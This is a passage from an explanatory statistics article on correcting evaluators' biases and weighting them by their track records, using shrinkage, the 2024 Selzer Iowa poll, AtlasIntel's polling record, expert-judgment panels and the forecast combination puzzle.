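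Shrinkage also predicts regression to the mean, in which evaluators with extreme records tend to have less extreme average errors in later cases. Of the 20 institutes, the one with the most positive average error would typically be at about +5.6 points. Its expected bias is only 0.44 times that, or about +2.5, which is also its expected average error over the next five cases. An observer might conclude that the institute had improved its methods, when it had merely stopped being unlucky. Francis Galton described this pattern in 1886, after finding that the children of unusually tall parents were also tall, but less so than their parents. An edition of FiveThirtyEight's *Pollster Ratings* lists a "mean-reverted bias" for each firm, which accounts for this effect.

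The assessor can check *Z* by comparing each evaluator's average over one set of *k* cases with their average over the next *k*. If biases are stable, the correlation between the two averages across evaluators should equal *Z*, here 0.44. A much lower correlation would mean that past averages contain more luck than the assessor assumed, or that the biases have changed.

### From accident insurance to baseball

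Actuaries developed the formula to set premiums for insurance against workplace accidents. An employer with few accidents on record might be careful or lucky, so the insurer had to decide how far below the industry rate to set the employer's premium. In 1914, Albert Mowbray asked how large a payroll an insurer needed to observe before it could rely on the employer's own record. Albert Whitney's *The Theory of Experience Rating* (1918) replaced this cutoff with a weight that increases gradually, *Z* = *P*/(*P* + *K*), where *P* is the amount of past experience and *K* is a constant. Actuaries call *Z* the *credibility* of the record.

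For decades, the choice of *K* was partly a matter of judgment. Hans Bühlmann's *Experience Rating and Credibility* (1967) derived it by dividing the year-to-year variance of a single policyholder's claims by the variance of true risk between policyholders. His derivation minimizes expected squared error, as above, and doesn't assume that claims or risks follow a bell curve.

Statisticians reached the same result by different reasoning. In 1956, Charles Stein showed that when someone estimates three or more unrelated quantities at once, the separate averages are not the best estimates. In 1961, he and Willard James gave a formula that pulls all the averages toward a common point. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve with known, equal variance, the formula has a lower expected total squared error than the separate averages, whatever the true values are. It uses the spread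 of the averages to determine how far to pull them, so the between-group variance doesn't have to be known.

Bradley Efron and Carl Morris explained the result with baseball in *Stein's Paradox in Statistics* (1977). They used 18 players' batting averages over their first 45 at-bats of the 1970 season to predict their averages for the rest of it. The formula gave a *Z* of 0.21, so it moved each average about four-fifths of the way toward the group average of .265. The total squared error fell from 0.077 to 0.022, and 16 of the 18 predictions improved.

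Stein's guarantee covers the total error across the group, not the error for each individual, which matters to an assessor interested in just one evaluator. Roberto Clemente led the group with a .400 batting average, and the formula cut his estimate to .294. He hit .346 for the rest of the season. Shrinkage replaced an overestimate of 54 thousandths with an underestimate of 52 because Clemente was an exceptional hitter. The correction for an evaluator with an unusual bias will likewise be too small until its record is long enough to raise *Z*.

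### How many past cases are enough?

Suppose an evaluator has a true bias of 2 points and a within-evaluator standard deviation of 5, as in the example. The assessor concludes that the evaluator is biased if the 95% interval around the average past error excludes zero.

| Past cases | *Z* | 95% margin on the average error | Chance of detecting the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.44 | ±4.4 points | 15% |
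| 10 | 0.62 | ±3.1 | 24% |
| 25 | 0.80 | ±2.0 | 52% |
| 50 | 0.89 | ±1.4 | 81% |
| 100 | 0.94 | ±1.0 | 98% |

The customary 80% chance of detecting a bias requires about 7.85 × (within-evaluator standard deviation / bias)² cases. For a standard deviation of 5 points and a bias of 2 points, that is 49 cases. With the same bias, a standard deviation of 3.5 points would require about 25 cases, and one of 10 points would require nearly 200.

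A short record can mislead even when it reaches significance. With five cases, the average error has to exceed 4.4 points before the interval excludes zero, so any bias the assessor detects will look more than twice as large as the true 2 points. The test would also miss a 2-point bias 85% of the time, so failing to detect a bias with five cases doesn't show that there is none. The shrunken estimate avoids this all-or-nothing decision by applying a partial correction from the first case.

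These numbers assume that the luck in each past case is independent, but polls of the same race share an error. When bias and scatter contribute equally, as in the Senate races, the design effect for five polls of one race is 1 + 4 × 0.5, or 3. A firm that polled ten Senate races five times each therefore has 50 past results but only the equivalent of about 17 independent cases. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues also found correlations between 0.39 and 0.50 in the biases of polls for different offices in the same state and year. When polls across the country lean the same way, as they did toward the Democrats in 2020, all of a firm's polls that autumn may provide little more evidence than a single case.

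Fewer polls are enough to estimate how a firm differs from its competitors, since comparing polls of the same race removes the error they share. Bon and colleagues had only 18 polls from the University of New Hampshire, but estimated that it leaned 1.3 points toward the Democrats, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Their model shrinks these estimates, and only 16 of the 39 firms had a lean of half a point or more. For eight of those 16, zero was within two standard deviations of the estimate. The University of Wisconsin's estimated lean was 1.1 points toward the Democrats, with a standard deviation of 0.59. Rasmussen's was smaller, at 0.95 points toward the Republicans, but its standard deviation was only 0.22, so of the two, only Rasmussen's lean was clearly more than luck.

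## How are the new result and the record combined?

The invented institute reported 7 passes in 10 for a model that repairs faulty programs, and the institute's five earlier results were 4 points too high on average. A company that wants to use the model can combine the new result with this record in three steps.

The first step is to subtract the institute's estimated bias:

**corrected result = result − *Z* × average past error**

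*Z* is the shrinkage factor from the previous section. Suppose that true biases differ between institutes with a variance of 5, or a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. The variance of this institute's past errors was 14.5, so *Z* is 5/(5 + 14.5/4), or 0.58. The estimated bias is 0.58 × 4, or 2.3 points, and the corrected result is 67.7%.

The second step is to work out how uncertain the corrected result is:

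**variance of the corrected result = *s*²/*n* + *t*²**

Here *s*² is the variance of one observation, which is *p*(1 − *p*) for a pass-or-fail trial, and *t* is the standard deviation of the *remaining bias*, the error left after the correction that more trials would not reduce. Part of this bias comes from uncertainty in the bias estimate, which has a variance of (1 − *Z*) times the between-evaluator variance, here 0.42 × 4, or 1.7. The rest is specific to the occasion, such as a shared error or a mishap. Sampling error in tests of 200 trials explains about 12 of the variance of 14.5 in the institute's past errors, which leaves 2.5 for these occasion-specific errors. The two variances add up to 4.2, so *t* is about 2 points.

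The third step is to average the corrected result with the prior, giving each a weight proportional to one divided by its variance:

**weight on the corrected result = prior variance / (prior variance + *s*²/*n* + *t*²)**

This weight minimizes the expected squared error, for the same reason that *Z* does. The variance of the combined estimate equals the weight times the variance of the corrected result. Suppose the company's prior was a pass rate of 50%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. The table shows the company's estimate after the real test of ten trials and after an imaginary test of 1,000 trials with the same 70% result.

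| | 10 trials | 1,000 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error from sampling alone | 14.5 points | 1.4 points |
| Standard error with the remaining bias | 14.6 points | 2.5 points |
| Estimate ignoring the record (standard deviation) | 60% (10.4) | 70% (1.4) |
| Estimate using the record (standard deviation) | 59% (10.5) | 67% (2.5) |

With ten trials, the record moves the company's estimate by about 1 point and barely changes the uncertainty. With 1,000 trials, it moves the estimate by almost 3 points and nearly doubles the uncertainty.

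The formulas use a normal distribution for every error, which is a rough approximation for ten trials. When the pass rate is near 0% or 100%, subtracting a fixed number of points can also push it outside that range, so the correction works better on the logit scale.

Election forecasters put similar terms into a single model. *Bayesian forecasting of electoral outcomes with new parties' competition* (2016) splits each poll's error into four parts, including one that all pollsters share in a given election and one specific to the poll. *Identifiability and Falsifiability* (2023) describes the model behind The Economist's American forecasts, which includes a stable bias term for each pollster, adjustments for telephone and internet polls, and a catch-all error term for each poll.

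### How many trials is a biased test worth?

An assessor can express the remaining bias as a loss of sample size. The effective sample size is then the number of unbiased trials that would give as much information as the test did:

***n*_eff = *s*² / (*s*²/*n* + *t*²)**

As *n* grows, *s*²/*n* approaches zero and the effective sample size rises toward its upper limit, *s*²/*t*². For a pass rate near 50%, *s*² is 0.25. If *t* is 0.05 (5 percentage points), the limit is 0.25/0.0025 = 100 trials.

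| Remaining bias (*t*) | 10 trials | 100 trials | 1,000 trials | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 9.8 | 86 | 385 | 625 |
| 5 points | 9.1 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 10 points | 7.1 | 20 | 24 | 25 |

An evaluator with a remaining bias of 5 points gains a lot by going from 10 trials to 100, but the next 900 add only as much information as 41 unbiased trials would. No number of trials can provide more information than 100 unbiased ones, though halving the remaining bias would raise that limit to 400. In a test as small as AISI's ten attempts at a cyber range, even a remaining bias of 5 points loses only about one attempt's worth of information.

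With very few trials, the record matters little unless the bias is large. Ignoring a known bias of 5 points raises the typical error from 15.8 to 16.6 points with ten trials, which is barely noticeable, but from 1.6 to 5.2 points with 1,000 trials. If a long record showed that the institute's marking scheme makes the pass rate for repairs 20 points too high, the correction would matter even with ten trials, because the company's estimate would be about 50% instead of 60%.

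### The Iowa Poll of November 2024

Three days before the 2024 presidential election, the Des Moines Register published its final Iowa Poll, which showed Kamala Harris leading Donald Trump 47% to 44% in a state Trump had won by 8 points in 2020. The pollster, J. Ann Selzer, had run most of the newspaper's election polls since 1987. She interviewed 808 likely voters by telephone and reported a margin of error of ±3.4 points, according to Center for Politics' *The 2024 Iowa Poll for President*. Trump won Iowa 55.7% to 42.5%, so the poll was off by 16 points on the gap between the candidates.

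Her earlier final polls for presidential races in Iowa had been much more accurate. The errors below are in the lead, rounded to the nearest point, and a positive error favors the Democrat.

| Election | Final Iowa Poll | Official result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Kerry +3 | Bush +1 | +4 |
| 2008 | Obama +17 | Obama +10 | +7 |
| 2012 | Obama +5 | Obama +6 | −1 |
| 2016 | Trump +7 | Trump +9 | +2 |
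| 2020 | Trump +7 | Trump +8 | +1 |
| 2024 | Harris +3 | Trump +13 | +16 |

Her reputation rested more on the times she had disagreed with other pollsters and been right than on the average size of these errors. Bleeding Heartland's *Top Iowa Republicans smear Ann Selzer* (2024) reports that seven of the last eight public polls before the 2020 election ranged from a 3-point lead for Joe Biden to a 2-point lead for Trump, while Selzer had Trump ahead by 7. In the 2014 Senate race, her final poll put the Republican Joni Ernst 7 points ahead when other polls showed a close contest, and Ernst won by about 8.

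Before the 2024 vote, commentators drew different conclusions from Selzer's record. Sean Trende, an elections analyst, called it "beyond reproach" but thought the arguments against the new result were stronger. In *What To Make of the Selzer Poll?* (2024), he advised readers to "toss it in the average" with the other polls. Semafor's *Iowa's top pollster shocks race with finding that Harris leads Trump* (2024) also warned against relying on a single poll. It added that Harris might still be winning the decisive states even if Selzer was off by "7, 8, or even 9 points". Elections Daily treated the margin of error as the largest possible miss and concluded that Trump could lead by at most about 5 points. On election morning, the pollster writing for Napolitan News (2024) praised Selzer's record but guessed that the poll was an outlier.

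### Three ways to read the poll

Imagine three assessors on the eve of the election. The first trusts the stated margin of error. The ±3.4 points apply to each candidate's share, and the margin on the lead is nearly twice as large, because a voter who switches from one candidate to the other changes the lead by two votes. For shares *p*₁ and *p*₂, the standard error of the lead is

**√( (*p*₁ + *p*₂ − (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²) / *n* )**

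which is 3.4 points here. The 95% interval runs from Trump +4 to Harris +10. If sampling were the only source of error, the chance of a Trump lead of 13 or more would be about one in a million.

After the election, the director of the Grinnell College National Poll told The S&B, the college's student newspaper, that the miss was "one of those one in 20 times" when the truth lies outside the margin. Sampling alone should make one poll in 20 miss the lead by more than 6.6 points, but a 16-point miss is far less likely. A reader commenting on Bleeding Heartland calculated that Trump's actual share was almost impossible given the margin of error, and wrongly concluded that there was reason to question Selzer's professionalism or ethics. His calculation rules out sampling error as the whole explanation, but it doesn't show whether the remaining bias was honest or dishonest.

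The second assessor uses only Selzer's five earlier presidential polls. Their errors average +2.6 points, with a standard deviation of 3.05, so this assessor corrects Harris's lead to 0.4 points. The past errors already include sampling error, so adding it again would count it twice. But the assessor must allow for the uncertainty in an average of five cases, which makes the standard deviation of the next error 3.05 × √(1 + 1/5), or 3.3 points. The multiplier for a record of five cases is 2.78, which gives a 95% interval from Trump +9 to Harris +10. This assessor puts the chance of Trump +13 or more at about 1 in 125.

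Sampling error alone gives the lead in a poll of 800 people a standard deviation of about 3.4 points. Selzer's five errors varied less than that, which no pollster can sustain however good her methods, so her record was probably a little lucky.

The third assessor also considers how far other pollsters have missed. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues' data show that the typical error of a state-level presidential poll was 2.5 points on one candidate's share, or 5 points on the lead. National polls have had similar errors. Peters's *Election Year Presidential Preference Polling and Voting Outcome* lists final polls as far back as 1936, and their errors on a candidate's share have a standard deviation of 2.67 points.

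Assuming true biases differ between firms by 2 points on the lead, the rest of the variance is 5² − 2², or 21. *Z* is then 5/(5 + 21/4), or 0.49. This shrinks the estimated bias from 2.6 points to 1.3 and makes Harris's corrected lead 1.7 points. The total standard deviation is 4.8 points, compared with 3.4 from sampling alone, so Selzer's 808 interviews had an effective sample size of about 390.

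This assessor still needs a prior, which can come from the other late polls of Iowa. 270toWin's *Iowa 2024 Presidential Election Polls* lists two from the last days of the campaign, with Trump ahead by 10 and by 6. Their average is Trump +8, the same as his winning margin in 2020. However, all three polls may share an error, and the data of Shirani-Mehr and colleagues imply that errors common to a race's polls typically shift the lead by about 3 points. The assessor therefore leaves the shared error out when weighting the polls against one another, then adds its variance back at the end. Selzer's poll gets a weight of 36%, and the combined estimate is Trump +4.5.

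| Assessor | Best estimate | 95% interval | Chance of Trump +13 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the stated margin | Harris +3 | Trump +4 to Harris +10 | 1 in a million |
| Uses Selzer's five cases | Harris +0.4 | Trump +9 to Harris +10 | 1 in 125 |
| Adds all pollsters' errors | Harris +1.7 | Trump +8 to Harris +11 | 1 in 900 |
| Adds the other Iowa polls too | Trump +4.5 | Trump +12 to Harris +3 | 1 in 90 |

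None of the intervals contains the result, but the last comes close. Trende's advice would have led to almost the same estimate with much less work, since a plain average of the three polls is Trump +4.3.

Leaving out the shared error would have made the third assessor overconfident. Treating all three polls as independent gives almost the same estimate, Trump +4.6, but reduces the chance of Trump +13 from 1 in 90 to about 1 in 650. Both of the other polls also understated Trump's lead, by 3 and 7 points. On the eve of the election, the assessor could widen the interval to allow for a shared error but could not know its direction. *Efficient scenario analysis in real-time Bayesian election forecasting via sequential meta-posterior sampling* (2025) describes the same weakness in a forecasting model where the expected uniform polling bias is zero, so the model may fail to detect a real one.

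The spread of all pollsters' errors is also uncertain. The 2.5-point figure comes from elections before 2016. The Center for Politics article cites an analysis of 322 national polls in 2020, which overstated the Democratic margin by almost 5 points on average. If the third assessor had instead used the larger errors typical of Senate polls, the chance of Trump +13 on Selzer's poll alone would have been about 1 in 55.

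### What the review found

Selzer published a 19-page analysis after the election. *Ann Selzer to step away from Iowa Poll* (Brasch, 2024) reports that she had "found nothing to illuminate the miss". Carol Hunter, the Register's executive editor, wrote of the review that "no likely single culprit has emerged".

The most informative part was a calculation that Selzer doesn't use in her published polls. Many pollsters ask respondents how they voted in the previous election, then weight the sample so those answers match the official result. When Selzer did this with the recalled 2020 vote, Harris's 3-point lead became a 6-point lead for Trump. The adjustment removes 9 points of the poll's 16-point error. The remaining 7 are just outside the 95% margin of error on the lead, so sampling error might account for many of them.

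Some of this evidence was available before the election. Trende noticed that Biden had won among the voters in Selzer's sample, though he had lost the state by 8 points. An assessor could have doubted this poll for that reason, whatever the pollster's record. But recalled votes are an imperfect check. Trende warned that people tend to remember voting for the winner, and Selzer doesn't consider such recollections very reliable. If some respondents wrongly remembered voting for Biden, the reweighting overcorrected.

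Selzer also objects to the adjustment in principle. In Iowa PBS's *Iowa Press* (2024), she said that a pollster can't know what the next electorate will look like. Her example was weighting later polls to match the electorate that re-elected Barack Obama in 2012. Her method starts with everyone who answers, over 1,100 people in this case, and weights them to match Iowa's census figures for age, sex and place of residence. It then keeps only those who have already voted or say they definitely will. She wondered whether leaving out people who would "probably" vote had made the screen too strict, but she had not interviewed them and couldn't check. She also thought Republicans might have been less willing to respond, or turnout might have shifted after the interviews ended on the Thursday before the election.

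Correcting for a bias estimated from earlier polls helps little if people's willingness to respond changes. The forecasting model in *Identifiability and Falsifiability* has an extra error term for polls that don't adjust for the partisan makeup of their samples, and lets that term vary during the campaign. Selzer's polls did not make this adjustment. Emerson College Polling's rival poll, reported in *Trump leads among both men and women in the Hawkeye State*, had Trump ahead by 10 and was weighted by party registration, among other things.

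### Why heavy-tailed errors suit short records

The second assessor gave Trump's actual lead a 1 in 125 chance. A bell curve with the same center and standard deviation would have given it a chance of about 1 in 33,000. The assessor avoided this mistake by using *Student's t distribution* (this *t* is not the *t* for remaining bias), which looks like a bell curve but has *heavy tails*, meaning that extreme values are much more likely.

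One reason to use Student's *t* distribution instead of a single bell curve is that five cases are too few to establish how much an evaluator's errors vary. The standard deviation of Selzer's five errors was 3.05 points, but a 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from 1.8 to 8.8. If it is 8, a 16-point miss isn't very surprising. The *t* distribution averages bell curves over all the plausible standard deviations, and its tails get thinner as the record grows.

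The second reason applies even when the record is long. An evaluator's errors may come from a mixture of ordinary and bad occasions. In an invented case, 95% of a pollster's errors have a standard deviation of 4 points, and the other 5%, when something goes badly wrong, have a standard deviation of 12 points. The chance of a miss of 16 points or more in one direction is then about 13 times what a bell curve with the same overall standard deviation implies. Yet this pollster has a 77% chance of getting through five elections without a bad occasion, so an assessor who sees only five elections will probably see no sign of the danger.

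Selzer's longer record fits this pattern. In her final polls for 33 races for president, governor or senator between 1996 and 2022, the errors on the lead had a standard deviation of about 3.2 points. A bell curve with that spread would put about 16 of the 33 errors within 2 points and about one beyond 7. In fact, 20 were within 2 points and three were beyond 7, including a miss of almost 10 points in the 1998 race for governor. The errors averaged +0.4, so most of the +2.6 in her presidential polls may have been luck. An assessor who fitted a bell curve to all 33 races would have been even more surprised by the 2024 result than one who used five cases.

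The Center for Politics article presents much the same record less favorably. It counts each candidate's share separately, including those for 2024, and finds that 28 of 68 estimates were off by more than 4 points. But in all of the 28 except Harris in 2024, the candidate did better than in the poll, as one would expect when undecided respondents eventually choose. The count therefore mostly reflects undecided voters, whose choices often raise both candidates' shares without changing the lead much.

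The third assessor can also use heavy tails, by replacing the bell curve for Selzer's poll with a *t* distribution that has the same standard deviation and tails as heavy as those for a record of five cases. The chance of Trump +13, based on her poll alone, then rises from about 1 in 900 to 1 in 160. An assessor who looks only at 95% intervals would miss this difference, because the interval stays almost exactly the same.

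Heavy tails also change how an assessor combines conflicting evidence. With bell curves, the weight on a result depends only on the variances, so a wildly surprising result gets the same weight as an expected one. With a *t* distribution, the weight changes by a factor of

**(ν + 1) / (ν + *u*²)**

where *u* is the distance between the result and the current estimate of the truth, in units of the distribution's scale. The number ν, the *degrees of freedom*, controls the tails, and a smaller ν makes them heavier. For a record of five cases, ν is 4. A result one unit away keeps its full weight, one three units away keeps 38%, and one five units away keeps 17%. The assessor recalculates the estimate and the weight in turn until both stop changing.

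### Was it reasonable to give her poll any weight?

Discounting surprising results would have been a mistake in several of Selzer's earlier races. If the other polls in 2020 averaged a tie, giving hers a third of the weight would have moved the estimate to about Trump +2, closer to his 8-point win. In 2024, the same weight moved the estimate from Trump +8 to Trump +4, further from the result. An assessor can't know beforehand whether the weight will improve the next estimate, and a single miss doesn't prove the weight was wrong.

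Selzer's method was another reason to take the poll seriously. According to Trende, many pollsters had started weighting by recalled vote, which might erase a real change in the electorate. He therefore gave more weight to an odd result from Selzer than to one from a pollster who used that technique. Semafor called her "above suspicion" of herding, or adjusting results toward those of other pollsters. A poll that doesn't share the others' errors gives an assessor more new information. In the third assessor's calculation, treating Selzer's errors as fully independent raises the weight on her poll from 36% to 42%.

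Trende also saw the limits of this argument. The New York Times/Siena polls didn't weight by recalled vote either, and their results were inconsistent with Selzer's. Independence only prevents an evaluator from repeating other people's errors. Selzer's light weighting left her poll vulnerable to an unrepresentative sample, which heavier weighting might have partly corrected.

Selzer had good reasons to trust her method. Before the 2008 Democratic caucuses in Iowa, her poll implied that 60% of participants would be first-time attendees. Political insiders told her that the figure had never been above 20%, but the actual figure that year was 57%. *Ann Selzer still searching for answers after final Iowa Poll* (Murphy, 2024) reports on an interview a month after the 2024 election, when she still didn't know what she would change if she ran another election poll. She was wary of pollsters who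 redesign their methods after a miss.

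## Does past accuracy predict the next result?

In the election where Selzer missed Iowa by 16 points, the final national poll from the Brazilian firm AtlasIntel had Donald Trump ahead by 1.1 points, and he won the popular vote by 1.5. The Western Journal's *Most Accurate Pollster of 2020 Shows Battleground Sweep for Trump* (2024) reproduces that poll and the firm's final figures for nine states. On average, the ten polls missed the official margin by 0.6 points. Sampling error alone would give polls of 2,000 people an average miss of about 1.8 points, so either the firm was lucky or its weighting removed much of the random variation.

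A year later, AtlasIntel's final poll for governor of New Jersey had the Democrat Mikie Sherrill ahead of Jack Ciattarelli by 50% to 49% (Wildstein, 2025, *N.J. governor's race is a dead heat, new poll shows*). She won by more than 13 points. The last poll in Quinnipiac University's *NJ Governor's Race* (2025) also understated her margin, at 8 points, but its error was less than half of AtlasIntel's.

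In November 2026, AtlasIntel was close again, putting Democrats 14.1 points ahead in the national House vote when the count was heading for a little under 14. AtlasIntel ranked itself first among 32 pollsters, according to Veja's *Brasileira AtlasIntel é a mais precisa nas eleições de meio de mandato*. Its state polls were less consistently accurate. The table compares some of its errors with those of Pew Research Center's polling averages.

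| Miss on the lead, 2026 (points) | AtlasIntel | Average of polls |
|---|---|---|
| National House vote | 0.3 | 4.7 |
| Texas, Senate | 6.2 | 8.9 |
| Texas, governor | 5.5 | 8.9 |
| North Carolina, Senate | 5.1 | 8.5 |
| Michigan, governor | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| Kansas, Senate | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| Iowa, Senate | 0.0 | 3.6 |
| Ohio, governor | 0.0 | 3.5 |
| Mean of 12 state races | 2.4 | 4.0 |

Most of AtlasIntel's figures come from *AtlasIntel crava resultados e lidera precisão em eleições nos EUA* in Tarde, a newspaper whose parent group is AtlasIntel's partner. These figures use vote counts from the day after the election. Later counts in Talking Points Memo's *How Much Did Polls Underestimate Democrats?* (2026), the source for North Carolina, would increase the errors in the Iowa and Michigan Senate races by about a point. The 12 races also leave out Alaska's Senate race, where AtlasIntel greatly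 overstated the Democrat's lead.

Political Wire published the Texas polls in *Democrats Lead in Texas for Senate and Governor* (2026) the day before the vote, so they are not in doubt. But A Tarde also repeats a claim that only two pollsters foresaw the Democrat James Talarico's victory in the Senate race. *James Talarico's chances of beating Ken Paxton* (Gibbs, 2026) lists five with him ahead, and the New York Times/Siena poll was closer to the result than AtlasIntel's.

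In RedState's *The Aftermath of the Blue Tsunami of 2026* (2026), a contributor to the Republican blog recalls praising AtlasIntel in 2024, relying on it in New Jersey, and then doubting it in 2026, when it was right. An assessor who weighted pollsters by the inverse of their average squared error could have made the same mistake. The average squared error of the ten polls from 2024 was 0.8. Adding New Jersey raises it to about 14, so that one poll would have cut AtlasIntel's weight by a factor of nearly 20.

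### Evidence that accuracy persists

Pollsters usually find respondents and weight their answers in much the same way from one election to the next, so some of their accuracy should persist. Marquette University's *Marquette Law School Poll again ranked No. 2* (2026) reports that the poll has been in the top ten of Nate Silver's ratings, or those of his former site, every year since 2019. But each year's ratings include many of the same poll results as the previous year's, which keeps the rankings stable even if accuracy changes. An individual firm's accuracy can also drop sharply. Silver ranked Trafalgar second to AtlasIntel among the most prolific pollsters of 2020, but Trafalgar's last Texas Senate poll in 2026 showed a tie, 12 points from the result.

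Roger Cooke developed a more controlled test for panels of experts. In his *classical model*, experts estimate unknown quantities, such as how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. They also answer about ten *calibration questions* from the same field, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each question, an expert gives a median and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time.

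The analyst then multiplies two scores for each expert. *Statistical accuracy* measures how easily chance could explain the mismatch between the expert's ranges and the true answers. If the ranges miss 7 answers out of 10, this score is close to zero, because a well-calibrated expert would do that badly only about once in 110,000 sets of ten questions. *Informativeness* is higher when the ranges are narrower. The analyst gives no weight to experts whose statistical accuracy is below a cutoff and weights the others by the product of their two scores.

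These weights naturally look good on the questions used to set them. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, therefore calculated the weights from 80% of each panel's calibration questions, tested them on the rest, and repeated this for every possible split. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of 33 studies. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, extended the test to 49 studies with 530 experts, and performance weights beat equal weights in 42. The combined score of performance weights on the held-out questions was typically 1.6 times that of equal weights. In the earlier 33 studies, the ratio had been 3.4 on the questions used to set the weights, so much of the apparent advantage came from fitting the weights to past cases.

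The remaining advantage came from narrower ranges, since average statistical accuracy was slightly lower with performance weights (0.43) than with equal weights (0.54). For point estimates, averaging the experts' medians gave errors 1.46 times as large as pooling their full distributions with equal weights, and 1.65 times as large as pooling them with performance weights. Performance weights therefore gave errors smaller than equal weights did by a factor of only about 1.13.

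To check whether experts really differ, Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers to each question among the members of a panel 1,000 times. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average statistical accuracy was higher than in 95% of the shuffled panels. Chance would produce two or three such studies. They estimate that luck could explain the differences in about a fifth of the studies. But shuffling can't distinguish lasting skill from a bad day that affected all of one expert's answers.

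Even where experts differ, their individual weights can be unstable. In a 2018 study of ice sheets, researchers repeatedly left out 3 of the 16 calibration questions. Only 8 of the 20 experts ever received any weight, and for 7 of those 8, the weight ranged from 0 to 1 depending on which questions were left out. Earlier tests of performance weights had mixed results. According to Colson and Cooke, Clemen found an advantage for them in 9 of 14 studies, which was not statistically significant. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage in 28 studies, but not when they expanded the set to 40. Cooke objects that these tests left out one question at a time, which shifts weight toward the experts who did badly on the missing question.

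### What an election model does with pollster quality

Election forecasters have much longer records to work with, but they don't always use them to rate pollsters' accuracy. FiftyPlusOne, an American poll aggregator, doesn't score pollsters on accuracy in its 2026 congressional forecasting model. It excludes firms that fail its methodological and ethical standards and roughly halves the weight of polls paid for by campaigns or partisan groups. Its other adjustments for individual pollsters correct for their house effects.

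For a firm with *n* polls in the current campaign, the model keeps *n*/(*n* + 5) of the firm's measured lean. This fraction is the shrinkage factor *Z* with a variance ratio of 5. The model gives little weight to the firm's lean in past elections, limiting it to about a fifth of the estimate for House races and a tenth for the Senate, because it is weak evidence of the firm's current lean.

A lean that the model can subtract is no reason to give a firm less weight. Only the unpredictable part of its error is.

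The model combines three forecasts, based on polls, background factors such as incumbency, and expert ratings of each race. It gives more weight to forecasts that were more accurate in earlier elections. In a backtest on past elections, using only data available at the time, the model's favorite won in 96.2% of 1,959 House forecasts and 95.3% of 170 Senate forecasts. High percentages were expected because many of those seats were safe. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, was 0.029 for the House and 0.049 for the Senate, compared with 0.25 for giving every candidate a 50% chance.

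The backtest covers the whole model, so it doesn't show whether an accuracy score for pollsters would have helped. The model's author concedes that only future elections can prove the model is as good as the backtest suggests.

### The forecast combination puzzle

Economists have often found that a plain average of several forecasts beats a combination with carefully estimated weights. According to *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015), Stock and Watson named this the *forecast combination puzzle* in 2004. The finding is puzzling because the best possible weights can't do worse than equal ones.

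Suppose two unbiased evaluators make independent errors with variances of 4 and 9, so their typical errors are 2 and 3 points. If the more accurate one gets a weight of *w*, the variance of the combined estimate is

**4*w*² + 9(1 − *w*)²**

The best weights are proportional to 1/4 and 1/9, or 69% and 31%, and give a variance of 2.77, compared with 3.25 for equal weights. Knowing the evaluators' accuracy perfectly would reduce the variance by about 15% and the typical error by only 8%, from 1.80 to 1.66 points. If the evaluators also shared an error with a variance of 4, the two variances would be 6.77 and 7.25, and the reduction in variance would fall to 7%.

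In practice, the assessor has to estimate the weights from past errors. Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attribute the puzzle to error in these estimates, and support this with simulations and by re-examining an earlier study by Stock and Watson. When the best weights are nearly equal, an estimated weight can easily be further from the best weight than an equal weight is. The table continues the example, assuming that the assessor knows both evaluators are unbiased and estimates only their variances.

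| Past cases per evaluator | Average variance with estimated weights | With equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.51 | 3.25 |
| 5 | 3.24 | 3.25 |
| 10 | 3.01 | 3.25 |
| 20 | 2.89 | 3.25 |
| Unlimited | 2.77 | 3.25 |

With five past cases, the estimated weights are no better than equal ones. Shrinkage helps, as it does with bias. Moving the weights halfway toward 50% reduces the variance to 3.04 with the same five cases.

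The possible gain from weighting grows quickly as evaluators differ more in accuracy. With two independent evaluators, it is 36% if one's error variance is four times the other's and 64% if it is nine times. This helps explain why weighting worked for Cooke's panels, where experts differed enormously. About three-quarters of the 530 experts gave ranges that would fail a standard test of statistical accuracy. Economic forecasts are often much more alike. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of 50 years of research, cites work by Elliott showing that the possible gain from the best weights is often too small to offset the error in estimating them.

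### Copying the consensus

An evaluator can build an excellent record by copying other evaluators. If ten firms publish independent polls with a typical error of 4 points each, the average of the ten has a typical error of 1.3 points. An eleventh firm that publishes roughly that average as its own result will have about a third of the typical error of any other firm, but an assessor who already has the ten polls learns nothing from it.

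The best weight for a new evaluator depends on how its errors relate to those of the existing average:

**weight = (*V* − *C*) / (*V* + *v* − 2*C*)**

*V* is the error variance of the existing average, *v* is that of the new evaluator, and *C* is the covariance of the two errors. For a copy of the average with a little random noise added, *C* equals *V* and the weight is zero. A real eleventh poll with a typical error of 4 points and a covariance of zero gets a weight of 9%. If the assessor went by accuracy alone, the copy would get as much weight as the ten real polls together. That would barely change the estimate, but the assessor would think the estimate's typical error was 0.9 points instead of 1.3.

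Smith and Wallis support the common advice to ignore covariances when estimating weights, because estimating them adds more error. That advice is risky if some evaluators copy others. FiftyPlusOne avoids one case of this by leaving out prediction markets, whose prices already reflect statistical forecasts like its own.

A record of being right when others were wrong is a better sign of independent information, and Selzer's reputation was based on such a record. AtlasIntel's 2026 House poll also qualifies, since it was about 5 points from the polling average.

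### Picking the winner afterwards

AtlasIntel's first place among 32 pollsters of the 2026 House vote is weak evidence of skill by itself, because one firm had to come first even if all were equally good. If their estimates had scattered around the polling average with a standard deviation of 3 points, there would have been a 53% chance that at least one firm landed within 0.3 points of the result, even though the average was off by 4.7 points. AtlasIntel's earlier success makes the evidence stronger, because a firm chosen before the election would have only a 1 in 32 chance of coming first by luck.

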